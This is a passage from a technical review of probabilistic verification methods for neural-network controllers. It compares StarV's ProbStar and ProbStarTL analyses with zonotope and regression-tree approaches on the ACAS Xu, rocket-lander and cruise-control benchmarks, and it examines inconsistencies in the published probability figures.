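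A more careful repair would keep the distribution of α and, for each α, spread β over its permitted range. This preserves the total mass but gives the wrong output distribution, because the true output is 0 with probability 0.49865 and any density for β gives that value probability zero. The only correct value of β for a given α is max(0, α), and a verifier that used it would have to treat the two signs of α separately, as splitting does.

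### Lower and upper probabilities

The relaxation does give valid results if β remains unknown within its bounds. For an event E, such as y ≥ 2, the verifier computes two masses:

- The lower probability is the mass of all α for which every permitted β satisfies E.
- The upper probability is the mass of all α for which at least one permitted β satisfies E.

The true β is always among the permitted values, so the true mass of E lies between these two numbers. In the example, every permitted β is at least 2 when α ≥ 2, and some permitted β is at least 2 when α ≥ 1. The bounds are therefore 0.0214 and 0.1573. The true mass equals the lower bound here because the bottom of the triangle is exact. For the event y ≤ 0.5, the bounds are 0.0214 and 0.6901, and the true mass equals the upper bound.

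When many neurons are relaxed, the values of α for which some combination of βs is suitable form the projection of a polytope onto the original variables. This projection is also a polytope, and its mass is an ordinary Gaussian integral, but computing the projection can produce a huge number of constraints. The lower probability of E is the star's mass minus the upper probability that E fails.

Wang and Tsiotras avoid the projection by enclosing the network's output f(x) between two linear functions of the input:

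f_low(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ f_high(x).

If f(x) > 0 means that the network is safe, it is certainly safe when f_low(x) > 0 and can only be safe when f_high(x) > 0. The probabilities of these two conditions are therefore lower and upper bounds on the probability of safety. If the input is Gaussian, both linear functions are Gaussian too, and no new random variable is needed. On a branch with sign constraints from earlier splits, the method also replaces each constrained neuron's input with its linear bounds, using the stricter condition for the lower probability and the looser one for the upper. The linear bounds hold only on a bounded input region, so an unbounded distribution again leaves some probability outside that region to account for.

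Relaxation causes the gap between the two probabilities, and further splitting narrows it. At each iteration, Wang and Tsiotras split the branch with the largest gap. They choose a neuron by its "uncertainty level", the probability that the upper linear bound on its input is at least zero while the lower bound is negative. In that case the sign of the input is undecided, so splitting on the neuron would itself leave a gap. Neurons in the first layer have an uncertainty level of zero because their inputs are exactly linear.

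Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda apply the same principle to whole sets in *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*. They count a set's mass towards the lower probability only if the set lies inside the event, and towards the upper probability if the set overlaps the event.

This principle could also improve StarV's filter. Instead of adding an unlikely star's entire mass to D, the verifier could pass the star through the remaining layers once, using the triangle relaxation to avoid further splits. If the enlarged output does not intersect the unsafe region, the star is safe and adds nothing to the upper bound. If the output lies wholly inside the unsafe region, the star's mass is added to L. Only undecided stars would contribute to the gap. StarV already has relaxed methods for yes-or-no verification. In the property 2 case, nearly all of the 0.054 that StarV dropped was safe,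 so even a loose relaxation might remove much of the gap.

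## Probabilities of temporal properties

Many requirements concern timing. For example, a driver might accept being slightly too close to the car in front for a tenth of a second, but not for half a second. *ProbStar temporal logic for verifying complex behaviors of learning-enabled systems* (2025) describes ProbStarTL, the temporal logic that Tran and colleagues developed for ProbStars. ProbStarTL can express such requirements, and StarV computes the probability that a control loop satisfies them.

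### The logic

A ProbStarTL formula describes a sequence of ProbStars X₀, X₁, …, X_T, one for each time step. The simplest formula is a linear inequality on the state, px ≤ q. The cruise controller's safe-distance rule has this form because it is linear in the two positions and the follower's speed. Tran's slides define all other formulas by combining such inequalities with "not", "and", "next" and "always". The formula □[a,b] φ ("always") holds at step t if φ holds at every step from t + a to t + b. The formula ◇[a,b] φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds at one or more of those steps, and is equivalent to "not always not φ". StarV also accepts "until", which it rewrites using "always" and "eventually". For example, "brake until the gap is safe, within two steps" means that the gap is safe now, after one step of braking, or after two steps of braking.

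All intervals have a fixed end, so a formula refers to finitely many steps and StarV needs only finitely many stars to evaluate it.

Most temporal logics assign a formula a truth value on a single run of the system. ProbStarTL assigns it a set of values of the predicate variables α, namely those that lead to runs satisfying the formula. This works because all the states along one sequence of branches share the same α. With x(t) = c_t + V_t α, the inequality px ≤ q at step t becomes

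(pV_t) α ≤ q − pc_t.

"Not" reverses an inequality, "and" intersects two sets of α, and "or" takes their union. "Always" intersects the sets across time steps, and "eventually" takes their union. The probability of the formula is the probability, under the Gaussian distribution, that α lies in the resulting set.

The intersections have to be between sets of α, not sets of states, because the states that are too close in X₃ may look very similar to the states that are too close in X₅ even if no single run is too close at both steps.

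### Normal forms

StarV first rewrites the formula as a list of alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative is a list of inequalities joined by "and", each tied to a time step. Tran and colleagues call this the abstract disjunctive normal form. It depends only on the formula. For example, "at step 1 or step 2, x is positive and stays positive for one more step" becomes

(x(1) > 0 and x(2) > 0) or (x(2) > 0 and x(3) > 0).

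StarV then takes a computed sequence of stars and substitutes c_t + V_t α for each state, which gives the computable disjunctive normal form. Each alternative is a ProbStar whose predicate is that of the whole sequence with one row added for each inequality.

The number of alternatives depends heavily on the order of the operators. The formula ◇[0,9] □[0,4] μ, where μ is a single inequality, has ten alternatives with five inequalities each. Swapping the operators gives □[0,9] ◇[0,4] μ, which requires μ to hold at least once in every window of five steps. Expanding this formula directly means choosing one of five steps for each of ten windows, which gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 alternatives before duplicates are removed. But its negation, ◇[0,9] □[0,4] (not μ), has only ten. To find the probability that the cars never stay too close for five steps in a row, a verifier can therefore subtract the mass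 of the runs in which they do from the total mass.

### A formula over two time steps

The scalar loop x(k+1) = x(k) − ReLU(x(k)) + w(k) shows how the alternatives interact with the branches from ReLU splitting. The formula ◇[1,2] (x > 0) has two alternatives, x₁ > 0 and x₂ > 0. The predicate variables α₁ = x₀, α₂ = w(0) and α₃ = w(1) are standard Gaussians, left untruncated here to keep the fractions simple. The controller splits on the sign of x₀ and then on the sign of x₁, giving four sequences of branches.

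| Signs of x₀ and x₁ | x₂ | Mass of the sequence | x₁ > 0 | x₂ > 0 | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | α₃ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| +, − | α₂ + α₃ | 1/4 | 0 | 1/16 | 0 | 1/16 |
| −, + | α₃ | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| −, − | α₁ + α₂ + α₃ | 3/8 | 0 | 1/16 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Total | | 1 | 3/8 | 5/16 | 3/16 | 1/2 |

The totals match the earlier calculation, and the rows show where the two conditions overlap. We can add the rows together because the branches are disjoint, but we can't add the columns for x₁ > 0 and x₂ > 0, because a run may satisfy both. In the first row, every run has x₁ > 0 and half also have x₂ > 0.

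### Inclusion and exclusion

The general correction for overlaps is the inclusion–exclusion formula. For alternatives S₁, …, S_n on one sequence of branches,

P(S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_n) = Σ P(Sᵢ) − Σ P(Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ) + Σ P(Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ ∩ S_k) − …,

where the sums run over single stars, pairs, triples and so on. Every intersection is another ProbStar, so StarV can estimate its mass in the usual way. The difficulty is that there are 2ⁿ − 1 terms.

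| Alternatives | Terms | Time at one millisecond per term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 milliseconds |
| 11 | 2,047 | 2 seconds |
| 21 | 2,097,151 | 35 minutes |
| 31 | 2,147,483,647 | 25 days |

Applying the formula to each sequence of branches separately reduces the number of terms. In the scalar loop, this takes at most 4 × 3 = 12 terms. Treating all eight combinations of sequence and alternative as stars that might overlap would take 255 terms, most of them zero.

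Sampling error is a second problem, because large terms of opposite sign have to cancel. Suppose 11 alternatives overlap almost completely, so that every term and the answer are close to the same mass p. If each of the 2,047 estimates has an independent error of 1%, the error in the answer is √2047 × 1%, or about 45%. With 21 alternatives, the error is more than 14 times the answer. Heavy overlap is likely in cruise control, where unsafe steps tend to follow one another.

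StarV's approximate algorithm computes only lower and upper bounds instead of the full sum. Tran's slides give the lower bound max P(Sᵢ), which holds because the union contains each of its parts. A simple upper bound is the smaller of Σ P(Sᵢ) and the mass of the sequence. For the scalar loop as a whole, these bounds are 3/8 and 11/16. When the bounds are computed for each row of the table and then added, both totals are exactly 1/2, because in every row one alternative contains the other or is empty.

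For some formulas there is a better way to count. Consider ◇[0,T] □[0,5] (too close), which requires the cars to be too close for six consecutive steps. Instead of adding overlapping alternatives, the verifier can add the masses of these sets:

- runs that are too close at steps 0 to 5
- for each t from 1 to T, runs that are safe at step t − 1 and too close at steps t to t + 5.

When the safe-distance rule is a single inequality, each set consists of one polytope per sequence of branches. For T = 30, this gives 31 positive terms instead of two billion with alternating signs. The sum counts a run once for each separate period of at least six unsafe steps, so it is an upper bound, and it is exact if no run has two such periods.

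### Adaptive cruise control

Tran and colleagues tested ProbStarTL on a cruise-control benchmark from ARCH, a competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. The controller, N5×20, has five layers of 20 neurons. They compared StarV with NeuroSymbolic, a 2023 method by Hashemi and colleagues, on a property they identify only by its number in the NeuroSymbolic paper.

| Steps | StarV: probability | StarV: time | NeuroSymbolic: robustness | NeuroSymbolic: time |
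|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9512 | 1.8 s | 26.9 to 48.2 | 13.5 s |
| 20 | 0.9512 | 5.9 s | 26.9 to 48.2 | 76.0 s |
| 30 | 0.9512 | 9.1 s | 26.9 to 48.2 | 137.2 s |
| 50 | 0.9512 | 29.0 s | 24.1 to 44.3 | 356.7 s |

StarV was 8 to 15 times faster than NeuroSymbolic, which combines the control loop and the formula into one large feedforward network and analyzes that. StarV computes the reachable stars first and then checks the formula on them, so it doesn't have to analyze the larger network.

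Taken at face value, a probability of 0.9512 suggests that the controller fails in about one run in twenty. It almost certainly doesn't. The StarV paper doesn't state the initial distribution for this test, but a standard Gaussian variable lies within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.98758, and

0.98758⁴ = 0.9512.

Four random variables would also fit the system, because NNV's version of the benchmark has four uncertain starting values. So 0.9512 is very probably the input mass. The conditional probability would then be 1, and the missing 5% would be tail mass.

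NeuroSymbolic's results support the same conclusion. Its robustness interval is entirely positive at every horizon, and a positive value means that a run satisfies the property. If both tools used the same set of starting states, every run from that set satisfies the property, so the mass StarV computes must equal the input mass. The experiment therefore shows that StarV is fast and reaches the same yes-or-no verdict as another tool. It provides little evidence about whether StarV computes probabilities accurately, since any verifier that tracks the total mass would get 0.9512 here.

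### Probability and robustness

Tran and colleagues correctly call the two sets of results consistent, but the numbers measure different things. NeuroSymbolic uses signal temporal logic, a standard language for requirements on robots and vehicles. In this logic, robustness is the margin by which a run satisfies a formula. For a single inequality such as the safe-distance rule, the margin is the spare distance in metres. For "always" it is the smallest margin over the time interval, and for "eventually" it is the largest. The robustness interval from 26.9 to 48.2 contains the margins for all starting states, regardless of how likely each state is.

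The margin and the probability of satisfying the requirement do not determine each other. A system with margins from −1 to 40 metres might violate its requirement half the time or once in a billion runs, depending on the distribution. The margin might be 27 metres or one centimetre when the probability of satisfaction is 1. In the table, the margin shrinks between 30 and 50 steps while the probability stays the same.

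Judging by the margins, the outer operator of the tested property is probably "always", because a longer horizon can only lower robustness under "always" and only raise it under "eventually". If the property concerns the safe distance, the cars must have started further apart than in the NNV test described earlier, where the follower had at most 10 metres to spare.

*pacSTL* (2025) combines the two ideas by attaching a probabilistic guarantee to an interval of robustness values. ProbStars could also provide both. Changing the safe-distance rule from 10 metres to 15 and rerunning the analysis gives the probability of having at least 5 metres to spare. Repeating this for several margins would give the distribution of the robustness, from which an engineer would learn much more than from the single probability of 0.9512.

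### Probabilities that fall as the horizon grows

Tran's slides contain a more demanding cruise-control example, in which the answer isn't simply the input mass. The formula is

◇[0,T] (too close ∧ □[0,5] too close).

The first "too close" is redundant, because □[0,5] already includes the current step, so this is the six-step formula from above. The slides give these probabilities:

| T | Probability |
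|---|---|
| 10 | 3.37 × 10⁻⁹ to 3.41 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 20 | 0.01902 to 0.01907 |
| 30 | 0.0121 to 0.0125 |

These three results can't all be correct for the same system and initial distribution. A run that satisfies the formula for T = 20 also satisfies it for T = 30, because the six steps that start by step 20 also start by step 30. The probability for T = 30 must therefore be at least 0.01902, but the reported upper bound is 0.0125. The difference is at least 0.0065, more than 15 times the width of the wider interval.

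The slide paraphrases the formula as saying that if the cars are too close, they remain too close for the next five steps. Requiring this at every step up to T wouldn't explain the reported probabilities either, because the requirement would become stricter as T grew and its probability could only fall. The reported values rise by a factor of more than five million and then fall by a third, which fits neither "eventually" nor "always".

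One possible explanation is that the three runs used different initial distributions, since the slides say only that the probabilities are conditional on the initial set X₀. Filtering could also be the cause. A longer horizon brings more splits and stars with less probability mass, so StarV may have dropped stars that satisfied the formula at T = 30. A valid upper bound would include their mass and so be higher than 0.0125, but StarV may have recorded too little dropped mass, as it did in the ACAS Xu test on property 3. Errors in a long alternating sum could also explain the result, but with 31 alternatives, full inclusion-exclusion would need about two billion terms per sequence of branches, so StarV more likely used the bounds that need less computation.

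A simple test would be to evaluate the T = 20 formula on the stars computed for T = 30. If the answer is below 0.019, the stars have lost probability. Plain simulation would also help. With 10,000 runs, the standard error on a probability of 0.019 is about 0.0014, small enough to distinguish it from 0.0125. The probability at T = 10 is far too small to check this way.

### Emergency braking and large linear systems

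Tran and colleagues also say that StarV can quantitatively verify temporal properties of the emergency braking system. The StarV paper gives no probabilities or running times for this system, so the published results for it are the yes-or-no ones from 2019.

The paper also reports verifying ProbStarTL properties of nine linear systems without a neural network, with up to 10,000 dimensions, but gives no individual results for these either. Systems this large are easier to verify than they seem, because a linear system never splits a star and the number of predicate variables depends on how many initial values are random. The number of random initial values can't be close to 10,000 if the bounds are three standard deviations from the mean, because the input mass would then be about two in a trillion.

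Computing the constraints is the most computationally demanding step. An inequality px ≤ q at step t needs only the row pV_t, but calculating V_t directly uses a matrix with 10,000 × 10,000 entries, which takes 800 megabytes. StarV instead simulates the system from each basis vector and keeps only the quantities that appear in the formula. If the formula involves fewer quantities than there are basis vectors, running the transposed system from each row p takes less computation in principle.

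Liu (2024), in a master's thesis supervised by Tran, describes how Krylov subspace methods speed up these simulations for ProbStars. Simulating a linear system from a vector v means multiplying v by the exponential of a large matrix A. Krylov methods approximate the result within the space spanned by v, Av, A²v and a few more products, where a small matrix replaces A. The Arnoldi iteration constructs this space for a general matrix, and the Lanczos iteration needs less computation when the matrix is symmetric. Bak, Tran and Johnson used the same technique in 2019 for yes-or-no verification and analyzed a system with one billion state variables, an extreme case with a favourable structure.

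Liu describes the resulting reachable sets as approximations, and estimated probabilities of rare events are sensitive to small errors in them. If a single constraint lies six standard deviations from the mean, moving it by a hundredth of a standard deviation changes the probability of falling beyond it by about 6%. A simulation accurate enough to plot the reachable set may therefore be too coarse to estimate a probability of one in a billion.

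## Published results and whether they agree

StarV's published probabilities for single networks come from two benchmarks, ACAS Xu and a rocket-landing controller. Two other groups have tested rival methods on the same networks, so the results can be compared.

### The two benchmarks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its full lookup table would take hundreds of gigabytes, so the developers reduced it to 2 gigabytes and then trained 45 networks to reproduce it. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system chooses the advice with the lowest score. In a network name such as 1-6, the first number indicates the previous advice and the second indicates the time until the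 aircraft lose vertical separation.

StarV's results concern three properties:

- Property 2: the other aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away and very slow (at most 60 feet per second, against at least 1,145). "Clear of conflict" must not get the highest score.
- Property 3: the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and approaching. "Clear of conflict" must not get the lowest score.
- Property 4: the other aircraft is equally close but flying the same way, more slowly. Again, "clear of conflict" must not get the lowest score.

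The original benchmark applies properties 3 and 4 to every network except 1-7, 1-8 and 1-9, presumably because those three are for aircraft whose altitudes will stay different for some time. Tran and colleagues test property 3 on 1-7 and property 4 on 1-9, so their finding that every input violates the property doesn't mean that the networks are faulty. These cases are ideal for checking a probability calculation because the correct answer is the input mass.

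*A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* (Goubault and Putot, 2024) gives the input distribution used for the 2023 ProbStar results. The inputs are independent Gaussians, each centred on the middle of its range, with the bounds three standard deviations from the mean. The 2025 input masses imply the same convention. In property 2 the other aircraft can be in any direction, so its bearing is a Gaussian centred straight ahead with a standard deviation of 60 degrees.

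The rocket-lander networks steer a simulated Falcon 9 first stage onto a platform at sea. Li and colleagues list nine inputs: two coordinates, two velocities, the tilt angle, its rate of change and the three previous commands. The outputs are the main engine's thrust, its angle φ and the side thrust F. Each network has five hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons. Property 1 requires the new command to have φ < 0 or F < 0 when the rocket is leaning 6 to 20 degrees to one side and still rotating that way, and the previous φ and F were zero or negative. Property 2 is the same requirement with the directions and signs reversed.

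### StarV's figures for ACAS Xu

In 2025 Tran's team ran 90 queries on networks that violate one of the three properties. The full set took about 24 hours on 16 cores, and individual queries took from five seconds to two hours. The paper reports results for three of the queries, each with and without filtering.

| Property, network | Threshold p_f | Output stars | Unsafe stars | Violation mass | Time |
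|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1-6 | 0 (exact) | 376,352 | 80,621 | 0.00000907 | 1,287 s |
| 2, 1-6 | 0.00001 | 4,874 | 2,662 | 0.0000039 to 0.0538 | 228 s |
| 3, 1-7 | 0 (exact) | 500 | 500 | 0.986574 | 7.5 s |
| 3, 1-7 | 0.00001 | 190 | 190 | 0.984972 to 0.985307 | 6.6 s |
| 4, 1-9 | 0 (exact) | 471 | 471 | 0.989244 | 7.2 s |
| 4, 1-9 | 0.00001 | 142 | 142 | 0.989244 | 5.4 s |

On property 2, dropping unlikely stars made the analysis more than five times faster but raised the upper bound to about 6,000 times the exact value. The yes-or-no tool nnenum took 1.6 seconds on the same case and Marabou took 167 seconds, because both stop at the first counterexample. NNV, which also searches for all counterexamples, took 13,740 seconds.

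### Weighted zonotopes

Goubault and Putot divide the range of each input into intervals and weight each interval by its probability. Each combination of intervals is a box, and its weight is the product of the intervals' weights. For property 2, they use 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 intervals for the five inputs, which makes 600,000 boxes. The bearing and the heading are divided most finely.

They then push every box through the network as a zonotope, which is a star whose predicate variables each run from −1 to 1 without further constraints. Zonotopes don't split. If a neuron's input x ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the output becomes

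y = λx − (λl/2)(1 + ε), with λ = u/(u − l),

where ε is a new variable between −1 and 1. On a graph of output against input this is a parallelogram with twice the area of the triangle relaxation. The price is some precision, but 600,000 boxes remain 600,000 zonotopes however many layers follow. The method gives ε a range and no distribution, so it avoids the trouble that extra variables cause for ProbStars.

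At the output, the total weight of the zonotopes inside the violating region is the lower bound on the violation probability, and the total weight of all those that touch it is the upper bound. Statisticians call these weighted sets a Dempster–Shafer structure. The calculation uses no sampling. For property 2 on network 1-6, it gives a violation probability between 0 and 0.020 after 46 seconds on a laptop. If the boxes have equal weights, about 12,000 of them overlapped the violating region and none lay inside it.

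Equal weights also limit the resolution. Each box would hold 1.7 millionths of the probability, so one undecided box would leave too much uncertainty to establish a violation probability of one in a billion. The result also depends on the grid, which Goubault and Putot chose by hand. A simple automatic refinement took 112 seconds on the same network and reached an upper bound of 0.0276.

In exchange, the method accepts inputs whose distribution is uncertain, such as a Gaussian with a mean anywhere between 0 and 1. The inputs must be independent. Goubault and colleagues have since extended the method to dependent inputs using copulas, functions that describe how variables depend on each other separately from their individual distributions. That version propagates intervals, which are less precise than zonotopes. In a small test with 1,000 intervals per input, it bounded a probability between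 0.064 and 0.093, while zonotopes had given bounds of 0.066 and 0.067.

The zonotope bounds are wide partly because they over-approximate. Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, propagate sample points instead of sets and prove error bounds for samples that cover the inputs densely enough. They tried this on ACAS Xu, partly to gauge how conservative the set-based bounds are. The experiment could help explain the wide intervals below, though it does not directly test StarV's estimates.

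### Boxes from regression trees

Li and colleagues also divide the input space into boxes, but they decide where to cut as they go. They start with a single box and repeat four steps:

1. Take the undecided box with the highest probability.
2. Run the network on random points in the box. If some are safe and others unsafe, favour points whose outputs lie near the boundary between the two.
3. Fit a regression tree to these points. The tree cuts the box along one input at a time, trying to separate safe points from unsafe ones.
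4. Check each piece with CROWN, a verifier that encloses the network's output between two linear functions of the input, and label the piece safe, unsafe or undecided.

The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of safety, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. The probability of a box has a simple formula, and the random points only determine where the cuts go. An unlucky sample can therefore widen the interval, but the interval will still contain the true probability.

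The loop stops once no undecided box has a probability above a set limit, which is 0.00001 for the ACAS Xu networks and 0.001 for the rocket lander. Like StarV's threshold, this limits the probability of each piece but not their total probability. The method has an advantage over ProbStars because it isn't limited to ReLU. On tanh versions of nine ACAS Xu networks, it produced intervals between 0.014 and 0.078 wide in 1 to 22 minutes.

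### Property 2 on nine networks

The table gives bounds on the violation probability, with running times in brackets. Both ProbStar columns contain the 2023 results as Goubault and Putot quote them.

| Network | Zonotopes | Regression-tree boxes | ProbStar, filtered | ProbStar, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0 to 0.020 (46 s) | 0 to 0.015 (47 s) | 0.0000028 to 0.053 (207 s) | 0.0000187 (1,424 s) |
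| 2-2 | 0.004 to 0.081 (48 s) | 0.008 to 0.076 (241 s) | 0.020 to 0.094 (299 s) | 0.0354 (2,103 s) |
| 2-9 | 0 to 0.077 (51 s) | 0.00006 to 0.046 (249 s) | 0.0003 to 0.107 (505 s) | 0.0010 (4,561 s) |
| 3-1 | 0.017 to 0.088 (44 s) | 0.028 to 0.077 (190 s) | 0.031 to 0.073 (203 s) | 0.0445 (1,086 s) |
| 3-6 | 0.017 to 0.111 (52 s) | 0.018 to 0.085 (360 s) | 0.021 to 0.107 (452 s) | 0.0336 (5,224 s) |
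| 3-7 | 0.00006 to 0.136 (44 s) | 0.0001 to 0.076 (386 s) | 0.002 to 0.075 (331 s) | 0.0040 (2,598 s) |
| 4-1 | 0.00001 to 0.054 (41 s) | 0.00005 to 0.038 (155 s) | 0.001 to 0.072 (305 s) | 0.0023 (1,871 s) |
| 4-7 | 0.013 to 0.106 (44 s) | 0.021 to 0.087 (382 s) | 0.021 to 0.108 (419 s) | 0.0410 (3,408 s) |
| 5-3 | 0 to 0.039 (40 s) | 0 to 0.027 (81 s) | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.033 (140 s) | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ (419 s) |

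All nine exact values lie inside the intervals from both rival methods. This is encouraging, but the intervals are too wide for it to be a strict test. Even on network 3-1, where the boxes give the tightest bounds in relative terms, the exact value could be a third too high and still lie inside the interval.

The zonotope method was 3.5 to 10 times faster than filtered ProbStar, although ProbStar ran on several cores of a slightly stronger computer. ProbStar's intervals were narrower on six of the nine networks.

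Li and colleagues report narrower intervals than filtered ProbStar on all nine. They assume an unbounded Gaussian in this comparison, so they add the tail mass of 0.0134 to ProbStar's upper bounds. The table omits that addition, and there ProbStar's intervals are narrower on 3-1 and 3-7. The fairer comparison depends on how far their own boxes extend from the mean, but they don't give the region they used for ACAS Xu. Their largest improvement over ProbStar is on 1-6, the network on which they tuned their settings by trying 250 combinations.

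The speed comparison also needs care. Li and colleagues ran their method on an RTX 4090 graphics card, while ProbStar can only use the CPU. On that machine, their method was 1.1 to 6.8 times faster. They also list much longer times for ProbStar without parallel computing, but these are 8.996 times the parallel times for every network. Measured ratios would vary between networks, so one column is probably calculated from the other. When Goubault and Putot ran filtered ProbStar on network 1-6 themselves, going from one core to eight cut the time from 1,489 to 425 seconds, a factor of only 3.5.

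ProbStar's exact analysis gives far tighter results than either of the other methods. For an unbounded Gaussian, its interval is as wide as the tail mass, 0.0134, which is narrower than any interval in the table. Inside the truncated region, it gives a single estimate. On network 5-3 that estimate is about two in a billion, whereas the boxes show only that the probability is below 0.027. At these settings, the faster methods cannot distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a billion. An engineer who needs that distinction would have to wait between 7 and 87 minutes for the exact result and trust the estimated star masses.

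### The rocket lander

Li and colleagues give only interval widths for the rocket lander, so the table compares widths. The last column gives the exact estimates themselves.

| Network, property | Zonotopes | Regression-tree boxes | ProbStar, p_f = 0.001 | ProbStar, p_f = 0.00001 | ProbStar, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.034 (78 s) | 0.652 (34 s) | 0.715 (141 s) | 0.067 (1,159 s) | 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ (5,904 s) |
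| 0, 2 | 0.014 (84 s) | 0.265 (24 s) | 0.832 (225 s) | 0.105 (2,216 s) | 0 (13,133 s) |
| 1, 1 | 0.020 (81 s) | 0.231 (19 s) | 0.554 (225 s) | 0.054 (1,230 s) | 8.7 × 10⁻⁸ (5,164 s) |
| 1, 2 | 0.0006 (69 s) | 0.079 (13 s) | 0.357 (117 s) | 0.016 (449 s) | 0 (1,496 s) |

The boxes did better than ProbStar here only because both methods discarded everything below 0.001, a threshold 100 times higher than in the 2023 runs. At the 2023 threshold, ProbStar's intervals are two to seven times narrower than the boxes', even after adding about 0.024 of tail mass for nine random inputs, but they took much longer to compute. An interval 0.652 wide gives very little information about a controller whose estimated failure probability is below one in ten million.

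The zonotope intervals are narrower than all the others except the exact results, and computing them took under 90 seconds on a laptop. Li and colleagues don't compare their method with the zonotope method. The list of interval counts for the zonotope runs has 11 entries, although the networks have nine inputs.

### Properties 3 and 4: a known answer

For properties 3 and 4 the violation mass should equal the input mass, but not all the published figures do.

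| Result | Property 3, network 1-7 | Property 4, network 1-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Input mass (correct answer) | 0.986574 | 0.989244 |
| ProbStar 2023, exact | 0.976871 | 0.989244 |
| ProbStar 2023, filtered | 0.9801 to 0.9804 | 0.9796 to 0.98 |
| StarV 2025, exact | 0.986574 | 0.989244 |
| StarV 2025, filtered | 0.984972 to 0.985307 | 0.989244 |
| Zonotopes | 1 | 1 |

The zonotope method's probability of 1 doesn't conflict with StarV's figures, because the two methods treat the Gaussian tails differently. Tran defines a star's probability as its mass without normalization, which leaves out the tails. Goubault and Putot cut off the outermost intervals at the bounds but keep their full weight, so the total remains 1 and the tail probability is assigned to the edge of the region.

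Their small test network shows the effect of this choice. It computes

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

with x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The output never falls below −2, and it equals −2 only when x₂ = 1 and x₁ ≥ 1. For a truncated Gaussian, the event y ≤ −2 therefore has probability zero. But the zonotope bounds with 1,000 intervals per input are 0.00006 to 0.00011. If all the tail probability of x₂ above 1 sits exactly at 1, the event has probability 0.00135 × 0.0668, or about 0.00009, which fits. On ACAS Xu the two conventions can differ by at most the tail mass. This explains the results for properties 3 and 4 and is too small to affect the comparisons for property 2 much.

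The 2023 exact figure for property 3 is harder to explain. It is too low by 0.0097, about the mass of five average stars out of the 500. A different truncation is an unlikely cause, because the bounds would have to be at 2.83 standard deviations, while the property 4 result from the same year fits bounds at three. The filtered lower bound of 0.9801 is also higher than the supposedly exact value, so at least one of the two must be wrong. Either missing stars or poor estimates of star masses could be responsible.

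By 2025 the exact results were correct, as was the filtered result for property 4. The filtered interval for property 3 still misses the correct value by 0.0013, apparently because StarV undercounts the probability mass it drops.

### Property 2 on network 1-6: several answers

The correct answer for property 2 on network 1-6 is not known, and the published estimates differ considerably. Goubault and Putot reran some of the ProbStar analyses, and their exact runs of this case on one laptop gave three different probabilities depending on the number of cores.

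| Calculation | Violation probability | Violations in 10 million samples |
|---|---|---|
| ProbStar 2023, exact | 0.0000187 | 187 expected |
| Rerun with 8 cores | 0.0000156 | 156 expected |
| Rerun with 4 cores | 0.0000068 | 68 expected |
| Rerun with 1 core | 0.0000072 | 72 expected |
| StarV 2025, exact | 0.0000091 | 91 expected |
| StarV 2025, filtered lower bound | 0.0000039 | 39 expected |
| Monte Carlo 2025 | 0.0000004 | 4 observed |

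Li and colleagues' paper gives an even more extreme value for network 1-6, but it is almost certainly a misprint. The paper lists ProbStar's upper bound on the probability of safety as 0.997192, which implies a violation probability of at least 0.0028, about 300 times StarV's 2025 figure. For the other eight networks, the paper's ProbStar upper bound equals one minus the 2023 filtered lower bound to within rounding. The same calculation for 1-6 gives 0.9999972, so the printed number appears to be missing three nines. The agreement on the other networks also suggests that the bounds come from the 2023 paper and not from a new run, since random estimates would rarely match so well.

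They also describe property 2 incorrectly, calling an output unsafe when "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, which is the condition for properties 3 and 4. They probably tested the right condition, because their intervals contain the exact property 2 result for all nine networks.

The variation between exact runs is more serious. The number of cores should not affect which stars the algorithm finds, so the variation probably comes from the random estimation of their masses. Independent errors should nearly cancel over 80,000 stars. If the stars had equal masses, a spread as large as that of the three reruns would require each estimate to have a standard deviation more than 100 times the star's mass. More plausibly, a few stars or rare samples with huge weights dominate the total, or the errors are correlated. In any case, the six digits in StarV's table are misleading, and the 2023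 and 2025 figures may differ only by chance.

Chance can't explain the Monte Carlo result. Even if the true violation probability were as low as the filtered lower bound, the chance of four or fewer violations in ten million samples would be only about one in a trillion.

Tran and colleagues don't state how they drew the samples. If they drew them uniformly from the input region, their result measures the volume of the violating inputs rather than their Gaussian probability. In the middle of the region, the Gaussian density is 79 times the uniform density, so violations clustered there could account for the 23-fold difference. Such a mistake wouldn't show in the results for Properties 3 and 4, because every sample from the region violates those properties under either distribution.

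StarV may instead overestimate the masses of very thin stars, for instance because the integration routine adds a little noise to the constraints. This would also go unnoticed in properties 3 and 4, where larger stars make up nearly all the mass. The rival methods can't distinguish between 0.0000004 and 0.0000187 either, since both lie well inside their intervals.

A larger simulation could show whether StarV's 2025 figure or the Monte Carlo estimate is right. At the speed Tran's team reports, simulating 100 million samples from the stated Gaussian would take about 37 minutes. The samples should contain around 900 violations if StarV's figure is right, and around 40 if the Monte Carlo estimate is.

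## Which parts of the guarantee are sound and which are approximate

StarV's probabilities depend on assumptions about the physical system, the geometry of the stars and the numerical integration. A bound is sound if it provably holds for the true value after accounting for all sampling and rounding errors. If even one assumption is poorly justified, the bound is only an estimate.

### The premises one by one

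| Premise | Basis | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The plant is linear and its matrices are known | Assumption | Friction, fitting errors |
| The random inputs are Gaussian with known μ and Σ | Assumption | Wrong variance, heavier tails, missing correlations |
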